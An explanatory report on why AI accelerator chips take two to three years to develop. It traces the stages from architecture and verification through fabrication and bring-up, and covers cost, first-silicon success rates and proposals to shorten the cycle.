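# The three-year chip design cycle: how it limits the growth of AI compute, and what would shorten it

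## What the chip design cycle is and how it is measured

The chip design cycle is the work of taking a processor from a first idea to working chips in large numbers. For the chips that train and run AI models, the cycle is long compared with how quickly the models change. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's systems and infrastructure, says the company needs two to three years to get from a hardware concept to deployment across its whole fleet, and complains that the delay limits how far it can specialise its chips (Converge Digest, *Cisco AI Summit*, 2026). *Coco* (2026), a paper on a software assistant for Google's chip architects, notes that early decisions on one generation of accelerators commit billions of dollars years before deployment.

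The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A delay of years therefore does not stop the total from growing, but it may slow that growth, or it may only leave the chips less suited to the models they run. Proposals to shorten the delay range from AI-assisted design to faster factories, and each acts on a different part of the work.

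### What an AI accelerator contains

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the huge amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Jeff Dean of Google pointed out in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) that neural networks mostly repeat a handful of operations, above all matrix multiplication, and that they tolerate low numerical precision. A designer can therefore leave out much of a general-purpose processor's circuitry and use the space for multipliers.

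*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes Ironwood, a Google TPU from 2025 that has the usual parts of an AI chip. Its compute units do the arithmetic. The most important are matrix multiply units, which are grids of small circuits that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. Vector units handle the rest of the arithmetic. The on-chip memory close to these units is fast but takes up room on the silicon, so Ironwood has only 128 mebibytes of it. Ironwood also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Its eight stacks hold 192 gibibytes, about 1,500 times as much as the on-chip memory. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so Google joins up to 9,216 Ironwoods into one machine, using six links on each chip. In *Our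 eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat has since announced two successors to Ironwood, one for training and one for inference, which means running a trained model.

### How makers state performance

The main measure of a chip's performance is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The peak figure is the number of operations per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Google's TPU v2 of 2017 had two matrix units, each a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and every cell did one multiplication and one addition per cycle. That makes 65,536 operations per cycle. At roughly 700 million cycles per second, this gives Google's figure of 46 trillion operations per second.

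A figure for operations per second means little unless the number format is given. Ironwood reaches 2,307 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and exactly twice that with 8-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues put the gain per chip since TPU v2 at about 100 times, but they compare Ironwood's 8-bit speed with TPU v2's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is about 50 times.

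Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between HBM and the compute units, can matter more than arithmetic speed. Ironwood's bandwidth is 7,300 gigabytes per second, so at its 16-bit peak the chip can do about 316 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves multipliers idle, as text generation often does. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), which describes the company's own accelerators, names HBM bandwidth as the most important factor in generative AI inference. The choice of measure also changes how fast the world's hardware seems to improve. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an index that includes memory and chip-to-chip links, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

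Buyers also compare chips by performance per dollar and per watt. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, sold for six times the price of its 2016 P100 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI. Google now values performance per watt more than performance per dollar, because it is hard to get enough electricity for new data centres.

Comparisons between chip makers need care because most published figures are peaks, which real programs fall short of by varying amounts, and because makers define terms differently. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of rival accelerators, reports that "utilisation" on Nvidia's chips means how busy the processor cores are, while Cerebras, another chip maker, uses it to mean arithmetic throughput. Some vendors add the two directions of a link together, which doubles its stated bandwidth.

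### Who does what

Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei decide what a chip should do and work out its circuits. Some share the work, as Meta does with Broadcom on its accelerators. All of them depend on electronic design automation (EDA), the software for designing and checking chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the EDA market, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

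The foundry manufactures the chip. TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which also packages the chip by joining the memory and processor into one unit. A data-centre operator then installs the packaged chips with power, cooling and networks. Epoch AI estimates that four large designers' chips contained about $53 billion of components in 2025, excluding the operator's equipment and buildings.

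This division of labour affects when a chip counts as finished. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so they can measure the cycle up to the point when their own services use the chip. Nvidia sells most of its chips, so its launch date is a poor guide to when a customer will have them running. Jouppi and colleagues claim that Google has an advantage because its engineers can tune models for a new TPU before it appears, whereas outside developers have to wait for an official release.

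Wong and colleagues divide the chip design cycle into thirteen stages. The designer plans the product and settles its architecture, then describes the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which states what they do in each clock cycle. In verification, engineers check that code against the specification. After a freeze on new functions, physical design engineers turn the code into an exact layout while software teams begin work on emulators. Sign-off, the last round of checks, comes before tape-out, when the designer sends the layout to the foundry. Fabrication takes three to four months. Engineers then test the first chips and build them into systems, and the foundry increases production. Many stages overlap, and a problem found late can send the team back to an early stage.

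### Development time, release interval and service life

Writers use "cycle" for three different lengths of time. Development time runs from the start of architecture work until the chips are in large-scale use. The release interval is the time between successive chip generations from one company. Service life is the number of years a chip must stay useful in a data centre to repay its cost.

A company that runs chip projects in parallel can have a release interval shorter than its development time. Suppose a firm needs three years to develop each chip and starts a new project every January. The 2024 project reaches large-scale use in January 2027, the 2025 project in January 2028, and the 2026 project in January 2029. Customers get a new chip every year, each based on architectural decisions made three years earlier. In a steady state, the number of projects under way equals the development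 time divided by the release interval. The firm could release chips twice as often by doubling its number of teams, without speeding up any stage of a project.

Meta's chips fit this pattern. The company says that hardware often reaches production two years after the workload projections behind its design, and that it can ship a new chip roughly every six months. Together, these figures imply that Meta has about four projects under way at once. Coverage of the announcement cites both development times and release intervals, which are easy to confuse. XPU.pub (2026), a site on the accelerator industry, says that it typically takes at least two years to get from the start of design to deployment. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* compares Meta's six months with an industry cycle of one to two years, meaning the time between releases.

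Yearly chip releases are weak evidence of shorter development, because running more projects in parallel would also make releases more frequent. *Cadence Brings Chip Verification to the Next Level with AI Agents* (Freund, 2026) credits AI design tools with part of the move by AMD and Nvidia from a release every two years to one every year. Cadence, which sells such tools, sponsored the article.

Service life is the hardest of these quantities to determine, because several other lifetimes are mistaken for it. One is the accounting lifetime. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that large technology companies write AI chips down over five or six years. Another is how long a chip is used to train frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute at publication. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last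 frontier model trained on it, across five chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards. Chips keep working long after that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that cloud companies retired several old Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch.

Zeoli's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a chip takes to pay for itself. An H100 bought in late 2023 cost about $40,000, including its share of servers and networks. At the rental prices that followed, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it recovered its cost in under a year and a half. At the $2.35 an hour that one-year contracts fetched in 2026, with the same running costs and the same 70% utilisation, recovering the $40,000 would take about three years and four months, before interest. That is close to Dean's 2019 rule that a chip must typically last at least three years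 to be economically viable.

SpaceDaily reports that some investors, including Michael Burry, think chips realistically last only two or three years. Rental prices are evidence against this, because six-year-old A100s still rent for at least two and a half times their running cost. But as Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, an old chip that still works does not prove the original spending was worthwhile.

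Dean concluded that chip architects have to predict where machine learning will be two to five years ahead. If a chip takes three years to develop and is then used for six, their predictions have to reach nine years ahead.

### Why published figures differ

Much of the disagreement about development time comes from measuring between different milestones. In a hypothetical project, architecture work begins in month 0, RTL coding begins in month 6, and tape-out follows in month 18. The first chips come back in month 22, the first racks enter production in month 26, and large-scale use begins in month 33. The same chip therefore takes 12 months from RTL coding to tape-out, 26 months from the project's start to the first racks in production, or 33 months from the project's start to large-scale use.

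Published figures vary in this way. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) reports the shortest figure from a completed project, 15 months for Google's first TPU. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, reports that a single customised chip often takes longer than 18 months to produce, but does not specify a starting point.

| Source | Length | Clock starts | Clock stops |
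|---|---|---|---|
| *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* | 15 months | Start of design | Deployment in data centres |
| Dean | 18–24 months | Start of project | Installation in a production data centre |
| Semiconductor Engineering | Often over 18 months | Not stated | Finished chip |
| XPU.pub | At least 2 years | Start of design | Deployment |
| Meta | Often 2 years | Design from projected workloads | Production |
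| Jouppi and colleagues | 2–3 years | Start of design | Deployment |
| Converge Digest, reporting Vahdat | 2–3 years | Hardware concept | Fleet-wide deployment |

Dean and Vahdat both speak for Google, and their figures are up to 18 months apart. Vahdat starts counting earlier, at the concept, and stops later, when the chip is in use across the fleet. Those extra phases could account for most of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Jouppi and colleagues also give two to three years for a span that sounds much like Dean's. The product has also grown in the meantime. Google deployed TPU v2 in air-cooled groups of 256 chips, whereas Ironwood has two compute dies (pieces of silicon) in each package and runs in liquid-cooled groups of up to 9,216. The 15-month TPU was simpler still. It only did inference, took its instructions from a host server and plugged into existing machines, which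 its designers chose partly to avoid delay.

The longest estimates come from companies that sell ways to design chips faster. Synopsys' *Neuchips achieves rapid AI accelerator chip development in 18 months* says that its customer taped out in 18 months instead of the three to four years such a chip often needs. That baseline ends at tape-out, before fabrication begins, so different endpoints cannot explain why it is longer than Google's. The founder of Cognichip, a start-up that promises to cut design time tenfold, told theCUBE that complex chips take five or more years to reach production. A new company with no earlier design to build on may well need that long. But a long baseline makes these companies' products look more effective, so the chip users' own figures are a better guide to what AI companies face.

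Targets for a shorter cycle are also hard to interpret without knowing where the cycle starts and ends. Lin and Hsiao report in *Google DeepMind pushes for faster ASIC design, energy efficiency* that Dean said in 2025 that Google hoped to cut a timeline of two years or more to between six and nine months, but they don't say which events mark the start and the end. If the target covers first RTL to tape-out, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has already met its upper end, taking nine months according to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. If it covers architecture to large-scale use, it is far more ambitious, because three to four months in the foundry would take up at least a third of the time.

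## From specification to tape-out

Before tape-out, a chip exists only as a specification, then as code, and finally as a layout file. The foundry uses that file to make masks, the patterned plates that print circuits onto silicon. Almost nothing physical limits the pace of this work, so it looks like the easiest part of the cycle to shorten, but much of it is checking, because nobody can rewire a chip once the foundry has made it.

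Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, Marc Swinnen of the software company Ansys estimated that a new Apple chip takes hundreds of designers 18 months, but he didn't break that time down by stage. The months in the table are therefore illustrative. They continue the hypothetical project from the previous section, which begins RTL coding in month 6 and tapes out in month 18.

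| Stage | Input | Output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload analysis and architecture | Forecasts of AI models, limits on cost and power | Specification and block diagram | 0–6 |
| Performance simulation | Candidate designs, sample workloads | Estimates of speed and power | 1–6 |
| RTL writing | Specification | RTL code | 6–13 |
| Verification | Specification, RTL code | List of faults, record of what the tests covered | 6–17 |
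| Synthesis | RTL code, the foundry's library of gates | List of gates and their connections | 8–15 |
| Floorplanning | Area budgets, list of gates | Positions of large blocks, power grid | 8–12 |
| Placement and routing | Floorplan, list of gates | Position of every gate and wire | 10–16 |
| Timing closure | Layout | Layout that works at the target clock speed | 12–17 |
| Sign-off | Layout | Approved layout file | 16–18 |

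These stages add up to 53 months but fit into 18 because they overlap. Engineers verify the first blocks while colleagues write the next ones, and they run trial layouts on unfinished code. Shortening a stage by a month brings tape-out forward by a month only if that stage is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the project's total length.

### Architecture and performance simulation

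Chip architects begin with workload analysis. They measure which operations take the most time in current AI models and how much data those operations move, then guess how both will change before the chip is in use. Managers add targets for performance, power, silicon area and launch date. According to Wong and colleagues, being a year late in a fast-growing market could make a project fail, so planners must also judge which ideas are too ambitious for the schedule. At this stage they contact suppliers to secure wafers, memory and packaging.

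The architects produce a specification and a block diagram, with an area budget for each block and a bandwidth for each connection between blocks. A cell from a matrix multiply unit can illustrate the rest of the process. The cell multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit running total. Suppose the architects want a grid of 128 by 128 of these cells, running at one billion cycles per second. Each cell then has 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to do one multiplication and one addition.

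Designers test choices like these before any circuit exists, using a performance simulator, a program that estimates how long a workload would take on a chip with a given number of multipliers, memory capacity and bandwidth. On Ironwood, for example, memory bandwidth would limit a workload that does 100 operations per byte to less than a third of the chip's 16-bit peak. Doubling the multipliers would use more silicon without making this workload faster.

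Architects repeat the exercise while varying the size of each unit, the width of each connection and the amount of memory. This is slow because there are many combinations to try, and because a more detailed model of the chip gives better estimates but takes longer to run. AI search tools have begun to speed up the exploration, but the main uncertainty is still whether the sample workloads resemble what the chip will run years later.

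### Writing the RTL

RTL engineers turn the specification into code, nearly always in SystemVerilog. The main line of code for the example cell is `acc <= acc + a * b;`. At each tick of the clock, it adds the product of `a` and `b` to the value in the register `acc`. A register is a row of flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit. A few more lines load new inputs and reset the total to zero. A checking program then scans the code for common mistakes without running it.

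On a typical large chip, only 20–30% of the RTL is new logic that the company designed itself, according to Wong and colleagues. The rest comes from earlier designs or from suppliers that license finished blocks, such as memory controllers. Writing the new code is often easier than making all the blocks work together. If a memory controller delivers data one cycle later than the multiplier grid is designed for, the chip can compute wrong answers even though each block meets its own specification. A late change to the chip's specification can also invalidate code in several blocks at once.

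### Verification

Estimates of verification's share of a project range from half to more than two-thirds. Wong and colleagues say it takes up to 70% of total effort, and SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports about 70% of project time since 2008. Participants in the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey that the EDA company Siemens runs with Wilson Research Group, put the share at roughly half. Part of the difference may come from a change in how Siemens recruits participants, so the lower figure is poor evidence that verification has become easier.

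The work is so large because a block with *n* bits of internal state can be in up to 2^*n* different states. The example cell has 48 bits, eight for each input and 32 for the total, which allows about 281 trillion states. At a million tests per second, trying one test from every state would take almost nine years. The multiplication alone is easy to test because it has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. The running total makes testing much harder because it carries the effects of earlier inputs forward. Ironwood's on-chip memory alone holds more than a billion bits. Many of a chip's possible states never occur, and many others behave alike, but engineers can still test only a tiny sample.

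Verification engineers mainly use simulation, in which a computer runs the RTL as a program. A test environment feeds in inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that computes what the block should do. Engineers write some tests by hand. For the rest, they define which inputs are legal, and a tool generates millions of random combinations of them. Running the full set of tests once on a complex chip can take thousands of core-hours, and teams rent cloud servers in the weeks before tape-out because they don't have enough of their own.

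Simulation misses any fault that no test triggers. In the example cell, the largest possible product is −128 times −128, or 16,384. After 131,072 such products in a row, the total exceeds the largest number that 32 bits can hold and wraps round to a negative value. Random inputs would almost never reach that point, because positive and negative products largely cancel out. An engineer who thinks of the problem can start a test with the total already near its limit and expose the fault within one cycle.

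Engineers measure coverage to decide when they have tested enough. Code coverage records whether the tests ran every line, took every branch and switched every signal. Functional coverage records whether they exercised particular situations, such as two blocks writing to the same address at once. Most test cases go quickly, but Wong and colleagues say the last 10% can take weeks of writing special tests. Even full coverage proves only that the tests reached everything on the engineers' list. Freund, writing for a company that sells AI verification tools, concedes that approval still depends on people judging whether the team thought of the right scenarios.

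Formal proof checks a design without sampling its inputs. An engineer writes a property, for example that the total is always zero in the cycle after a reset signal. A solver then either proves the property for every possible input and state or produces a sequence of inputs that breaks it. This works well for control circuits and communication protocols but often fails for wide arithmetic circuits. In a multiplier, the middle bits of the product depend on nearly all the input bits, so the solver cannot split the problem into small independent parts. Formal proof also misses a bug if nobody wrote a property that rules it out, or if the property repeats a mistake in the specification.

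Emulation runs a chip design much faster than simulation does. Engineers load the RTL onto large arrays of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. Wong and colleagues give a speed of 50 million cycles per second, about 1,000 times faster than simulation in software. At that rate, one second of a one-gigahertz chip's operation takes 20 seconds to emulate, compared with more than five hours to simulate. Engineers can therefore run an operating system and real programs on the design, and software teams can begin work before the chip exists. Siemens (2026) announced that it and Nvidia had run trillions of cycles in days on an FPGA system. A trillion cycles is only about 17 minutes of operation at one gigahertz. Emulation also reproduces the chip's logic but not its wires, voltages and temperatures, so it cannot show whether a signal will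 arrive too late on the finished silicon.

Some faults escape all these methods. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products in which each block is correct, coverage is complete, the formal properties pass and the software starts up in emulation, yet the chip fails when its parts interact under real conditions. In the example, no test of a single cell would show what happens if a demanding program makes all 16,384 cells switch at once. The supply voltage would dip, every gate would slow down, and some cells might store wrong totals.

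The workload is also growing. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity rises by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. If both rates hold, the effort per chip grows by a quarter each year and doubles roughly every three years. AI tools may change the rate of productivity growth. Siemens reports that 82.8% of participants in the survey used them in verification beyond the pilot stage, but only 9.0% called them broadly integrated.

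Managers declare an RTL freeze once the tests meet their coverage goals and no serious bugs remain open. After that, engineers may change the code only through a formal change order, and each change requires new verification.

### From code to layout

Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The synthesis tool picks the gates from a library of ready-made cells that match the foundry's manufacturing process. For TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the library holds tens of thousands of cells, because each kind of gate comes in several layouts and strengths. Stronger gates switch faster but leak more power. For the example cell, the tool might use 64 small gates to multiply single bits and a tree of adders to sum the results. A formal tool then checks that the netlist behaves exactly like the RTL.

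The synthesis tool tries thousands of alternatives to balance speed, area and power, but it has to estimate how long the wires will be. Suppose it predicts 600 picoseconds for the multiplication, 230 for the addition and 80 for the registers at either end. The total of 910 picoseconds leaves 90 to spare.

Floorplanning fixes the outline of the chip and the positions of its largest blocks. Engineers want the multiplier grid close to the memory that feeds it, and they need a power grid that can supply the whole area without large drops in voltage. If a team adds a feature and its block outgrows the area allotted to it, the neighbouring blocks have to move and their wires get longer.

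Placement tools then assign every gate a position in rows across the chip, and routing tools connect the gates with metal wires. A high-performance AI processor can have 19 layers of metal. The lowest layers have thin, high-resistance wires that suit short distances, while the thick wires at the top carry power and clock signals. Packing the gates tightly shortens the wires but can leave too little room for all of them, so the tools have to balance wire length against routing space. They have to do this for very large designs, such as AMD's MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies.

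On a new manufacturing process, even a very fast design team may have to wait for the foundry. The foundry describes each process in a process design kit, a package of cell data, electrical models and layout rules, and keeps revising the kit while customers are designing. Revisions can tighten the layout rules, which may force engineers to redo finished work. Wong and colleagues say that serious design work usually starts with version 0.5 and that production tape-outs use version 1.0. For Intel's 18A process, lead customers had an engineering release of version 0.5 in March 2023, and Intel released version 1.0 to foundry customers in July 2024. Intel launched its own first 18A processors in January 2026, 34 months after the early kit.

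### Timing closure and sign-off

Once the layout exists, engineers can calculate delays from the actual wires. On advanced processes, signals often spend more time in the wires than in the gates. In the example, the wires turn out longer than the synthesis tool assumed. The multiplication now takes 740 picoseconds and the addition 280. With 80 for the registers, the delays add up to 1,100 picoseconds, 100 more than the clock cycle allows. At the planned clock speed, the cell would sometimes store the adder's output before the addition had finished.

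Physical design engineers try local repairs first. They swap in stronger gates and move cells closer together, which cuts the multiplication to 700 picoseconds and the total to 1,060. That is still 60 picoseconds too long, so the company has two options. It can slow the clock to about 943 million cycles per second, which reduces the grid's arithmetic speed by almost 6%. Or it can send the block back to the RTL engineers, who put an extra register between the multiplier and the adder. Including register delays, the multiplication then takes 780 picoseconds in one cycle and the addition takes 360 in the next, so both fit within the 1,000-picosecond limit.

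The repair changes only a few lines of code, but each product now reaches the running total one cycle later, so the circuits that control the grid have to wait one cycle longer before reading the results. Verification engineers have to update the reference model, the tests and every formal property that depends on the old timing. The new register adds 16 bits to the cell's state, which multiplies the number of possible states by 65,536. Across the grid it adds 262,144 flip-flops, which need space and power that the floorplan may not have. Synthesis, placement, routing and all the checks then start again for that part of the chip. If this happens after the RTL freeze, fixing a shortfall of 60 trillionths of a second can delay the project by weeks.

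Engineers repeat this loop until every path on the chip is fast enough, a process called timing closure. It is hard to schedule because a repair in one place can lengthen the wires in another. Engineers run trial layouts early to reduce the risk. A large project has dozens of these loops under way at once.

In sign-off, engineers repeat the checks under less favourable conditions. Transistors from the same factory vary in speed, and the supply voltage and temperature vary in use. A chip designed for 0.75 volts may have to work anywhere from 0.675 to 0.825 volts. It has to meet its timing with the slowest transistors and stay within its power budget with the leakiest ones. These requirements conflict because the stronger gates used to speed up slow paths also leak more. Other programs check that the layout matches the netlist and follows the foundry's thousands of geometric rules. The output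 is a layout file of several gigabytes, ready for tape-out.

### How often the first chip works

Despite all this checking, the first manufactured version of a chip usually needs changes before production. In the 2026 Siemens survey, only 5% of the participants who worked on custom chips (about 16 of 320 people) reported success with the first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. In earlier surveys, the figure was about 30% for many years.

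The long decline is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 the company recruited participants from industry lists, including members of its own training site, and that since 2024 it has used a sample provider that screens for relevant experience. The 2024 and 2026 results are comparable with each other, but only loosely with the earlier ones. Some of the fall between those two years may also reflect harder chips in the sample, since Siemens reports more participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators. Siemens also sells verification software and benefits if customers think the problem is getting worse.

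Most projects in the 2026 survey were behind schedule. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75% were behind schedule in 2024, up from about two-thirds in earlier surveys. Delays are so common that a company's announced launch date for a chip is better read as a target than as a forecast.

Errors in logic and function have long been the leading cause of failure. SemiWiki attributes about half of the failures to them in an earlier survey that recorded 24% first-silicon success. The next most frequent causes were analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. The functional flaws came from design mistakes and from specifications that were wrong or changed during the project. Better checking of code against a specification would not catch errors in the specification itself. Reused and licensed blocks contributed less than new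 design errors did, which supports keeping proven circuits.

Participants in 2026 still named functional errors as a major cause, along with firmware, safety, security, power and timing. Harry Foster's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns against explaining the decline by a single factor, such as a shortage of engineers or schedule pressure. Discussing the 2024 results, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argued that there are too few difficult leading-edge chips to account for the whole drop. Inexperience may also contribute. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster reports that the decline is especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies.

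This evidence doesn't establish a failure rate for leading AI accelerators, whose makers have more money and experience than most of the companies in the survey. But it suggests that a plan with no time for a second version is optimistic.

### What a design costs, and what an error costs

The best-known estimates of design cost come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports the IBS estimate for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process. Software accounts for about $314 million and verification for about $154 million, together nearly two-thirds of the total. The estimate assumes that the company owns no earlier designs and has to create everything itself.

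Hardly any company is in that position, and IBS has lowered its estimates before. Semiconductor Engineering found that between 2014 and 2018 IBS cut its estimate for a 16/14-nanometre chip from about $310 million to $106 million, and for a 28-nanometre chip from about $85 million to $51 million. Proportionally similar cuts would reduce the $725 million to roughly $250–435 million. Freund gives $200–300 million for a typical chip, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below* says the cost from design to working silicon can easily exceed $100 million. A few hundred million dollars is a reasonable estimate for a leading-edge chip from a company that can reuse earlier work. A family of chips on a new architecture can cost far more, because the company also pays for the architecture and its software.

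An error that isn't caught before manufacture adds to this cost. A set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and a revision that needs new masks delays volume production by months. For AI chips, the delay costs far more than the masks. Wong and colleagues say that being three months late can cost billions of dollars.

That makes teams cautious, but each additional month of checking also delays the chip. Suppose a revision would set production back by five months. Counting time alone, one more month of verification is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of needing that revision by more than 20 percentage points. Early in a project, when tests are finding serious faults every week, a month of checking may easily do this. Near the end, when new faults are rare, it probably does not, and a company that expects to make a second version anyway may do better to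 tape out and learn from the first.

The engineers who make the decision may have different incentives from their company. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in May 2026 that he expects the first version of a chip, known as A0, to go into production. Engineers keep their jobs if they need a second version, B0, but not if they need a third. Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, thinks the policy fits Intel's need to recover from years of delays, but notes that critics might expect it to discourage bold ideas. A team under such a rule has good reason to reuse old circuits and run one more round of tests, even when an earlier tape-out would bring the product to market sooner.

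## From tape-out to chips in data centres

After tape-out, the work moves from computers to factories. Vera Rubin, the platform that Nvidia began shipping in 2026, took about a year or more to go from tape-out to the first racks sold. Faster design would have let this stage start earlier but would hardly have shortened it.

### Masks and wafers

The foundry first adjusts the layout with software, because light distorts patterns this small, and then draws each mask with electron beams. Before 7-nanometre production began, Semiconductor Engineering reported a survey in which mask makers needed about 7 days for a 28-nanometre mask and expected to need nearly 10 for the 10- and 7-nanometre generations. The factory can start on the lowest layers before the masks for the top ones are ready, and another Semiconductor Engineering article notes that some designers begin fabrication while they are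 still routing the wires. Mask making therefore adds perhaps a week or two to the schedule, even though a full set has dozens of masks.

Wafers travel through the factory in lots, usually of 25. For each mask, machines coat the wafers with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern onto it, and then etch, implant or deposit material. Engineers call the whole sequence for one mask a mask layer, and they state a factory's speed in days per layer. This gives a simple estimate:

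fabrication time = number of mask layers × days per mask layer

TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. Robert Leachman, who studies factories at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8. If each mask counts as one layer, an average factory would take 81 to 122 days to process a wafer, and one of the best would take about 65.

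Leachman's rates are old, but the result agrees with later figures. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* gives about three months for the 5-nanometre process, and Wong and colleagues give three to four months for current chips. Newer processes tend to take longer. The most advanced processors can have more than 100 mask layers, according to *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the electronic components trade association ECIA. At Leachman's rates, 100 layers take 100 to 150 days. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2021 that 3-nanometre production would start in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because the wafers take so long to finish. Shilov's *TSMC Roadmap Update* (2021) puts the number of process steps at well over 1,000.

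The first wafers can move faster. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon, and say that customers can save several weeks by paying for priority "hot lots". If the masks take ten days, 8 to 12 weeks leaves 0.6 to 0.9 days for each of 81 layers. Volume production rarely runs that fast, so the 8-to-12-week estimate probably describes small early lots or processes with fewer layers.

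Priority helps because wafers spend most of their time waiting. Leachman pointed out that a scanner, the machine that projects the pattern, may take only a minute per wafer, but a lot can still take 45 minutes because no wafer moves on until the whole lot has finished. If each of 1,000 steps takes 45 minutes, processing takes 31 days, and a lot that spends 81 to 122 days in the factory waits for the other 50 to 91.

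Foundries could shorten the queues by leaving machines idle more often, but the machines are too expensive for that. In the simplest textbook queue model, a batch of wafers waits four times its processing time at a machine that is busy 80% of the time, and nineteen times at one that is busy 95% of the time. Real factories schedule their work better than the model assumes, but waiting times still rise steeply as a factory approaches full use. TrendForce (2026), a market-research firm, reported in May that utilisation at TSMC's main 3-nanometre site was high and that customer queues showed little sign of easing.

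A long fabrication time delays the arrival of a new chip, but it does not by itself reduce the number of wafers a factory produces each month. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the time a lot spends in the factory equals the number of lots in progress divided by the number started per month. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a factory with 12,000 lots in progress that processes 4,000 a month. Each lot takes three months, but the factory still ships 4,000 lots every month.

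Design software cannot remove this delay, because the factory has to build the transistors before it can lay wires over them, and finish each layer of wiring before it starts the next. Extra machines raise output and shorten queues, but each wafer must still go through its thousand steps in order. Designers can affect the delay mainly through their choice of process. Google's first TPU used a 28-nanometre process, which typically has 40 to 50 layers and would take 40 to 75 days at Leachman's average rates. That helps explain how Google got from the start of design to deployment in 15 months.

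### Packaging, testing and bring-up

A saw cuts the finished wafer into separate dies. Lithography machines cannot expose a die larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, so the makers of the largest accelerators join several dies in one package. TSMC does this for Nvidia with a method called CoWoS, which mounts the compute dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin base that carries the wires between them. ECIA says that assembly and testing add four to eight weeks for semiconductors in general. An accelerator with several dies and memory stacks may well need the upper end of that range, and a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can add more time.

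Test machines feed each chip thousands of input patterns, prepared during the design phase, and check the outputs. Manufacturers can still sell a chip with a few faulty cores by switching those cores off. Nvidia almost never sells a GPU with all its processing units enabled. Engineers also run chips above their normal temperature, usually for 72 to 168 hours, to find those that would fail early.

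Bring-up begins with the first packaged chips, the A0 version. Engineers mount them on special boards, load the firmware written on emulators, and see whether the chip starts. Sometimes it doesn't, but more often it runs and misbehaves in ways the emulator could not reproduce. Engineers can work around some of these faults by changing the firmware. For others, they use a focused ion beam to cut and add wires on a single chip, which lets them test a repair before paying for new masks.

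Qualification overlaps with this work. The chip's maker sends samples to customers and server companies, who test them in their own boards and adapt their software. Nvidia shipped its first Rubin samples in late February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. The first paid-for racks followed about six months later, in August. Companies don't usually publish how much of such a period they spend finding faults and how much they spend building up production.

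### What a fault found in silicon costs

The company can change the firmware without making new wafers. If a firmware change is not enough, it makes a new stepping, which is a revised version of the chip. The cost of a stepping depends on whether the revision affects the base layers, which form the transistors, or only the metal layers that connect them.

A minor stepping, from A0 to A1, usually changes only metal layers. Designers prepare for this by scattering spare gates across the chip, which new wires can connect to fix an error. The company keeps its masks for the base layers and has to verify only a small change. A major stepping, from A0 to B0, repeats design, verification and physical design, and usually needs a complete new set of masks.

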